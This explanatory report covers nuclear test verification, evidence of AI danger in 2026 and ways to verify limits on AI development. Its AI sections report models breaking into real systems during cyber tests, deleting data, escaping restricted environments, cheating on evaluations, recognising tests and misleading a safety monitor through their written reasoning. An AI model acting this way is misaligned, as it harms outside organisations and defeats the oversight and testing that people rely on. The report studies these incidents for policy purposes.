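The table assumes the factors apply to yield. If they apply to wave amplitude instead, and the formula's slope of 0.75 still holds, a cavity in hard rock with a factor of 20 to 40 would hide about 300 to 750 tons. This may be why Dando thought a cavity could conceal hundreds of tons or even a kiloton. The case in the bottom row is the least likely, because China held its known tests at Lop Nur in granite and other rock.

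SWP multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons, and argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments are much smaller. The reasoning is circular because the yield is that large only if the explosion was decoupled, and nothing in the public record shows that it was. Without that assumption, the yield is 10 tons, which chemical explosives could easily supply.

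The yield of the 2020 event matters for what China could have learned from it. The Academies thought that tests below 100 tons would help mainly with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and that tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could improve more advanced designs. The event's plausible yields span both ranges.

### What cameras and inspectors might have added

Digging a cavity also leaves traces. By Kitov's rule of thumb, a one-kiloton explosion needs a cavity about 20 metres in radius. At the same depth, a 200-ton explosion would need a radius of about 12 metres, which means removing some 6,700 cubic metres of rock, or 900 loads for a 20-tonne lorry.

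Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite pictures of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March 2020 and from 25 June, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. The comparison cannot rule out a test, because China could have dug the cavity before March or used another part of the very large site. Later pictures show new tunnels and drilling rigs, and one analyst believes two recent shafts are most likely for nuclear tests. These later pictures are better evidence of preparations than of a test in 2020.

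China could probably settle the matter. Richards told *Science* that China's earthquake agency must have records from stations much closer to the event, and suggested that outsiders encourage China to share them. China has not, and SWP treats its silence as a reason to take the charge seriously. The United States hasn't published its evidence either. Yeaw declined to say whether it had anything beyond the seismic record, such as intercepted messages or radioactive gas collected by aircraft.

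A government might also run such a test for reasons other than developing new weapons. Designers need to know that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive goes off by accident at a single point. During the testing pause of 1958 to 1961, while the United States was demanding that the Soviet Union accept inspectors, Eisenhower approved a series of very small nuclear experiments near Los Alamos to check this. A safety test can also release far more energy than planned. One American test in 1957 was supposed to release almost none but produced the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT.

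If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and then requested an inspection. The treaty limits each inspection to an area of 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across, so one inspection could not have covered both of the CTBTO's positions. Inspectors would also have needed to arrive quickly, because half of the most useful xenon isotope decays in about five days. By the time DiNanno spoke, more than five years after the event, they could only have looked for the cavity.

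### Threats to resume testing

DiNanno made the accusation more than three months after President Trump announced, in late October 2025, that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others. Trump's energy secretary soon said that this meant tests without nuclear explosions. President Putin ordered his officials to prepare options, and his spokesman said that Russia would test only if the United States did. That autumn, 168 states voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution in support of the treaty, and only the United States voted against it.

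This order of events does not show that the charge was false. American concern about Lop Nur went back to 2019, under the same president, and the Biden administration had shared it. But the seismic record was more than five years old, and the public evidence does not explain why officials dropped "probably" and made a flat accusation in February 2026. Officials then used the charge as an argument for testing. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that Yeaw said in August that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing while seeking an arms control agreement.

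Many American specialists oppose resuming nuclear tests. They argue that the United States has held 1,054 tests and China 45 by the usual count, so China would learn far more from a new round. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, argues for resumption and cites the charges against both Russia and China. A simple American test would take six to ten months to prepare under a directive from the 1990s, and a fully instrumented one would take two to three years.

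On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada site. The Energy Department said the experiment would improve the detection of decoupled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The experiment also used radioactive tracers, which can show how gas escapes through rock. Measurements like these could narrow the range of muffling factors in the table, the largest source of uncertainty about the 2020 yield. Russia has complained about earlier experiments of this kind in Nevada. To observers abroad, they resemble the tunnel explosion that the United States accuses China of setting off at a nuclear test site.

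Reciprocal visits to test sites could ease suspicion on all sides without waiting for the treaty. The Biden administration had invited Chinese and Russian observers to Nevada, but both countries declined. Rusten suggests placing neutron detectors beside each experiment, because a self-sustaining chain reaction gives off far more neutrons than one that dies out. The detectors would measure the kind of chain reaction the treaty forbids, which seismometers cannot do. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported on 6 October that Washington was pressing Beijing for reciprocal visits and that the two governments were discussing them. Three days later, in *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, said that no state was openly violating it.

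In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia. Floyd described the exercise in an interview with Kommersant, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). The organisers planted clues but used no nuclear material. One team played the inspectors, another the country under suspicion, and a third the governments that had requested the inspection. No real inspection can take place until the nine missing states ratify the treaty.

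## 2023 to 2026: Evidence that AI is dangerous, and what governments did with it

In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the dangers of general-purpose AI, software that learns from huge amounts of data and can write, program, answer questions and operate a computer. They commissioned a shared scientific assessment, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), sorts the dangers into misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons; malfunctions, which could include people losing control of AI systems; and the effects of wide use, such as lost jobs.

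The evidence is much better for some of these dangers than for others. Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, though nobody has systematic figures on how often. Evidence on loss of control comes mainly from laboratory studies and theory, and Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed could not yet cause it. Outsiders also have less access to evidence about AI than they had to fallout, which students could find with a Geiger counter. The companies that make AI models own most records of what the models do.

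Harm evidence on AI comes from incidents that have happened, tests of what models can do, tests of how they behave, and forecasts.

### Break-ins that began as tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers. In the usual exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in three such exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

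Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs to find these cases. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, among runs it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed, and the search found no other case as serious.

In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into one outside system and stopped after concluding that the system was real.

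In July Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It had changed its view by September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the record with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the outside systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece were much more likely to treat it as real. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything.

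Anthropic was judging its own product, but much of the September account counts against the company. The company admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It also admits that it was wrong to leave some safety training out of Mythos 5, which it did partly because staff found the version without it more usable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently, with access to records and employees.

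The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble with the same model while comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It had deliberately left internet access on, to see what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions*, AISI recorded 19 actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the American company OpenAI, took the other two. CyberScoop reported that AISI accepted its design had "to some degree" enabled this, but it had not anticipated anything so severe.

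### Twelve attempts, twelve successes

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially something dangerous. In December 2026 AISI published the results of one called Zero Energy, which simulates the computer network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. In earlier simulations the institute had planted a weak route for models to find, but this time it planted none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed.

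GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a test network on its own in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed in all 12 attempts only about 5 per cent of the time (0.78<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.05), so GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is about 78 per cent or more, with 95 per cent confidence. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

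Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work. The network was smaller than most companies' and had automatic defences but no security staff watching it. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. But the models had no internet connection and no human to steer them. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

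The improvement in models during 2026 is easier to establish than the size of the danger. In April, by AISI's account, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier and weaker simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which it expected to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. A test that the best models always pass can't measure how much better the next one is.

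AISI thinks its result supports OpenAI's own rating of the two models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, OpenAI's highest level. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The company still released GPT-6.2 Astra, with tighter safeguards for the public and a less restricted version for approved security specialists.

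Tests for dangerous capabilities are more like measurements of a bomb's yield than of the dose from its fallout. They show what a model could do in the wrong hands, but the harm also depends on who gets access and how good the defences are. Companies have taken precautions even when the results were inconclusive. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

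### How models behave

Other tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. After the break-ins, Anthropic built an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. In ordinary programming tasks that could not be finished within the rules, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

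Newer models are not always better behaved. In September AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The institute also looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get round the rules. Cheating makes scores harder to interpret, because a model may reach the right answer in a way the test was not meant to measure.

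### When the model recognises the test

A test of a model's behaviour is useful only if the model would act the same way outside the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. Nuclear monitors had to allow for governments that muffled their explosions, but the presence of a seismometer didn't change how rock carried the signal.

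In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test may have shown only that they guessed correctly. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing about the real internet, and the test cannot show whether the newer models would also mistake a real setting for a simulated one.

Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but it may mislead them. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, the share rose to about 50 per cent. The model's claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor. This warrants some caution about the search of 481 million records, because a Claude model did the second pass,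 although the search found all four known incidents again.

Ordinary benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, have a different fault. They usually record how often a model answers correctly on one try, which hides how unreliable it may be. In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, reported results on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, including on close variants of a question.

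For criminal use, a model's best performance matters, because a criminal can try repeatedly and needs only one success. A test with too little time or money will understate that performance. For accidents, the worst performance matters, and it may be rare. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If all runs were alike, a check of 1,000 would miss that behaviour 96 per cent of the time. The runs differed, which makes testing harder but also lets testers look for the conditions that bring the behaviour out. Anthropic had never before tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

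### Forecasts

AISI estimates how fast cyber ability is growing by measuring the length of task a model can finish by itself, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or growth of nearly six times a year, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since done better than projected.

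A trend line cannot show when the trend will end. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that AI progress to 2030 will slow down, continue or speed up sharply, and they use four OECD scenarios to cover the range. Harm is even harder to forecast. Scientists could estimate the harm from fallout by multiplying the radiation dose by an estimated risk per unit of dose, though they disagreed about that risk. Nobody has an equivalent formula for converting the length of the hacking tasks an AI can complete into money stolen or hospitals shut down.

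### How much proof a government needs

AI changes quickly, and evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that does no good, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Their report does not resolve it, because its terms exclude policy recommendations.

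Some researchers and politicians want a high standard of proof. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced models, saying that policy had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that governments should adopt policies that commit them heavily only if evidence of the risks meets a high standard. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wanted to know the marginal risk first, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. This is sensible, because if a search engine gives a criminal the same help, restricting AI will have large drawbacks and protect few people.

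Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory, and others give no warning. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded. They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more research to delay regulation. Five of the seventeen people who wrote Bommasani's article had ties to companies that the article did not disclose.

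These arguments give more reason to distrust a clean record than to accept any particular estimate of the danger. Nine safe flights can be followed by a disaster or by a tenth safe flight. Interested parties may abuse the demand for proof, but the demand may still be reasonable in a given case.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they work, such as duties to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do. But they think it is a reason to adopt rules about how developers work now, because those rules produce evidence. They answer the objection that such paperwork burdens companies by saying that the large developers have already promised to do much of it. Another objection is that these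 rules will lead to stricter ones, and they reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

The incidents of 2026 support Casper and colleagues on reporting. Outsiders learned of the four Claude break-ins because Anthropic searched its own records and published the results. But an international limit on AI development is the first kind of rule, so by Casper and colleagues' reasoning, thin evidence might justify delaying it.

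The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI needs exceptional treatment. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), quoted by Casper and colleagues, they call it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, since there are no past cases to calibrate against. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations had to adapt. They argue that the same delay gives societies time to respond to AI, and makes a model's abilities in the laboratory a poor guide to its effects. They would rather strengthen defences than restrict development, because they fear restrictions would concentrate power in a few hands.

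Some of the evidence from 2026 fits this view. The break-ins followed an ordinary configuration error, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented them by isolating the tests from the internet. It has since built monitors that reliably catch the same behaviour. Zero Energy had no human defenders, so it shows little about how a well-staffed company would fare.

Slow adoption by customers did not protect anyone from the break-ins, because Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a test. People have also adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. By early 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, though many of them may use AI only for simple tasks. The lack of past cases is a good reason to distrust any precise probability of disaster, including a low one.

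### Who assesses the evidence

People on different sides of this argument worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bommasani, Kapoor and Casper were in its writing group, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. As in the 1957 dispute over fallout, they disagree less about the measurements than about what the measurements justify.

The report's writers had full discretion over its text, whereas the governments on UNSCEAR, the UN radiation committee, had negotiated over the wording of its conclusions. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback. The advisers' countries include China but not the United States. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts. AISI runs part of the secretariat, so the British government is more closely connected to the report than other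 governments are.

The report depends on outside data, though, and much of it comes from the companies. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves. The report is also slow for its subject, since it covers only evidence published before December 2025. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow nearly sixfold in the following year.

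The UN General Assembly set up its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, which addresses one of Casper and colleagues' complaints. The panel summarises existing research, so it too depends on other people's measurements, and it does not prescribe policy.

AISI makes its own measurements and has studied more than 30 advanced systems since it was founded in 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal testers, it is independent of the developers, but it needs their cooperation. For its test of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave it a pre-release version with the safeguards off, which an outsider could not have obtained. No American, Chinese or UN body has published a comparable test of the same model.

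### What governments had done by December 2026

Governments have used measured evidence most directly in cyber defence. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The British government's case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* cites AISI's evaluations as a reason to try out the same kinds of model in defending public services. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar approach.

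International action on AI development has gone no further than declarations and appeals. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that they promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. The promises would produce more evidence, much like Casper and colleagues' second kind of rule, but they are voluntary.

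Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, bases its argument on a forecast that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. AISI published the Zero Energy result the day after Burnham's call. He may have known of it, since the institute is part of the British government, but the result concerned hacking and did not test whether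 AI can improve itself.

American legislators have proposed more detailed controls, though none had become law by 4 December. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, like the summer's break-ins, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. All three bills would make decisions depend heavily on evaluations, which models may recognise as tests or cheat on.

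In November, China's state planning agency promised to speed up legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theoretical journal Qiushi, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Of these official and semi-official statements, that warning comes closest to citing observed behaviour. The essay's further warning that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival is a forecast.

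Clearer evidence of danger might lead rival governments to cooperate. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or an unambiguous experiment could create a consensus that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, a view that is now disputed. They cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Cuban example offers only limited encouragement, because the test ban that followed was partial. The break-ins of 2026 were also far smaller than either event. They led to new monitoring at Anthropic and an investigation by METR, but the United States and China have not begun to negotiate a limit.

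## 2023 to 2026: What a limit on AI would measure and how a breach would show

Nobody can measure an AI model's danger directly, so governments negotiating a limit on AI development would first need to choose a proxy, as nuclear negotiators did when they limited the place and size of explosions. The main candidates are the computation used to train a model, its scores on tests, and how well it predicts text. Governments would then have to find out whether other countries were keeping to the limit, without the fallout and ground waves that helped reveal nuclear tests.

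### Counting operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Anyone who knows a developer's equipment can estimate it:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Suppose 5,000 chips run for 90 days. Each is rated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the same as Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, and in practice reaches 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

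Several laws already use this measure. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on advanced models also uses 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers who cross these thresholds take on duties but may continue training, whereas an international cap would forbid the run.

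Compute was a good proxy while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that this approach might be reaching its limits and that companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. That reasoning uses computation every time someone asks a question, and a cap on training would not count it.

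Better training methods further weaken the link between computation and capability, because a developer can get more out of the same number of operations. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could stay within a fixed cap and train a model that would once have required nine times as many operations. To keep excluding such models, governments would have to lower a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> within two years, which is close to the European threshold.

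The latest published measurements give a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year. At that rate, a developer at the cap could train a model that would have needed 3.5 times as much compute two years earlier.

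Their largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, ten million times fewer than a run at a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements that do little for small runs help large ones much more. Companies also keep their best methods secret. The rate for the largest models is therefore probably higher than 1.9, but outsiders cannot say by how much.

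Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects models to keep improving even if governments cap compute below what developers already use. The same cap would therefore correspond to different capabilities in different years, just as magnitude 4.75, the threshold the United States proposed in 1960, corresponded to different yields at different test sites.

### Testing the finished model

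Governments could instead limit what a model can do. Capability evaluations measure what worries governments more directly than compute does, but a test stops being useful once every new model passes it, as AISI found with its simulated networks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

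Test scores have no natural unit either, whereas a kiloton is the same amount of energy in any year. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain as a rise from 85 to 100. A treaty could set a maximum score, but negotiators could not say how much more dangerous a model ten points higher would be.

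Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspectors from a rival state would need to establish that they had the right model, that neither side could steal the other's secrets, and that the test worked. Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that could run only code both sides had approved, without showing either side the other's data. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state, and a secure chip would not fix a flawed test. Baker and colleagues add that a government might prove that a model had scored below an agreed threshold and still not know whether the threshold was set at the right level.

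### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is

L = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>)/N

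where N is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and its perplexity, e<sup>L</sup>, would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, a better predictor is likely to have new abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor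 AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the models' log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki's range is 0.02 wide, so crossing it would have taken eleven months at the earlier rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one. Across that range, the typical probability that a model gives the right token rises only from 49.7 to 50.7 per cent, so a limit there would need very exact measurement. OpenAI's test sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

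Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on a series of thresholds and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

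Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not give a figure for the first limit, or say who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says that it paused work on its strongest models in September after one of its agents got out of a training environment, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Shared limits would spare a cautious company that disadvantage, so OpenAI has a commercial interest in them as well as a safety one.

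### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) summarised them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than another OpenAI model, o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

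OpenAI's own chart shows the same weakness over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Perplexity would not have reflected most of OpenAI's progress in those years. It has become more informative since GPT-5.3, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

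Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the absurd example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give any word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick. To catch subtler ones, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. In some cases, they might still be unable to tell whether a company had changed its training methods to evade the limit or for ordinary reasons.

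Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI and might not want a rival to choose the measure. But Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining, and that scores are hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim explains that comparison is difficult because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a text equally well, with the logarithms adding up to 700, but one reads it as 1,000 tokens and the other as 1,300, they score 0.70 and 0.54. The second wrongly appears much more advanced.

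Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set for comparing models' perplexity, and researchers can adjust the scores for how each model splits text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* made this adjustment for 19 open-weight models, then used the adjusted scores to estimate how quickly a perplexity limit would lose its meaning. Among models with the same perplexity, the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (range 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models.

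On those figures, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' unreleased models. Even so, Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party enforced it.

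Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies also report how well people oversee AI agents and how each company divides its computing power. A released model's general capability is the only one of these that outsiders can measure without the developer's help.

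### How a breach would show

Whichever quantity governments chose, they would have to check that each country had described its declared training accurately and was not training other models in secret. Both checks depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips instead of searching for hidden data centres, because secret sites may be hard to find and several distant sites can train one model together. The chips come from a narrow supply chain, which is easier to monitor.

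Some records already exist. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips, twenty times as many as in the example above. The trade data are evidence of smuggling, but they don't show how the chips are being used now.

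Inspectors could count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that none left. They could also check a chip's location remotely by having it reply to messages from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but a government that extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

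Satellites can easily find the largest data centres, which use about a gigawatt of power, but they are much less useful for finding small sites. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 5,000 chips need about 7 megawatts, which a large factory might use. Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures as a supplement to stronger methods. Power meters inside a declared data centre would help more, because they could show that chips were busier than their owner claimed. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to disguise the training.

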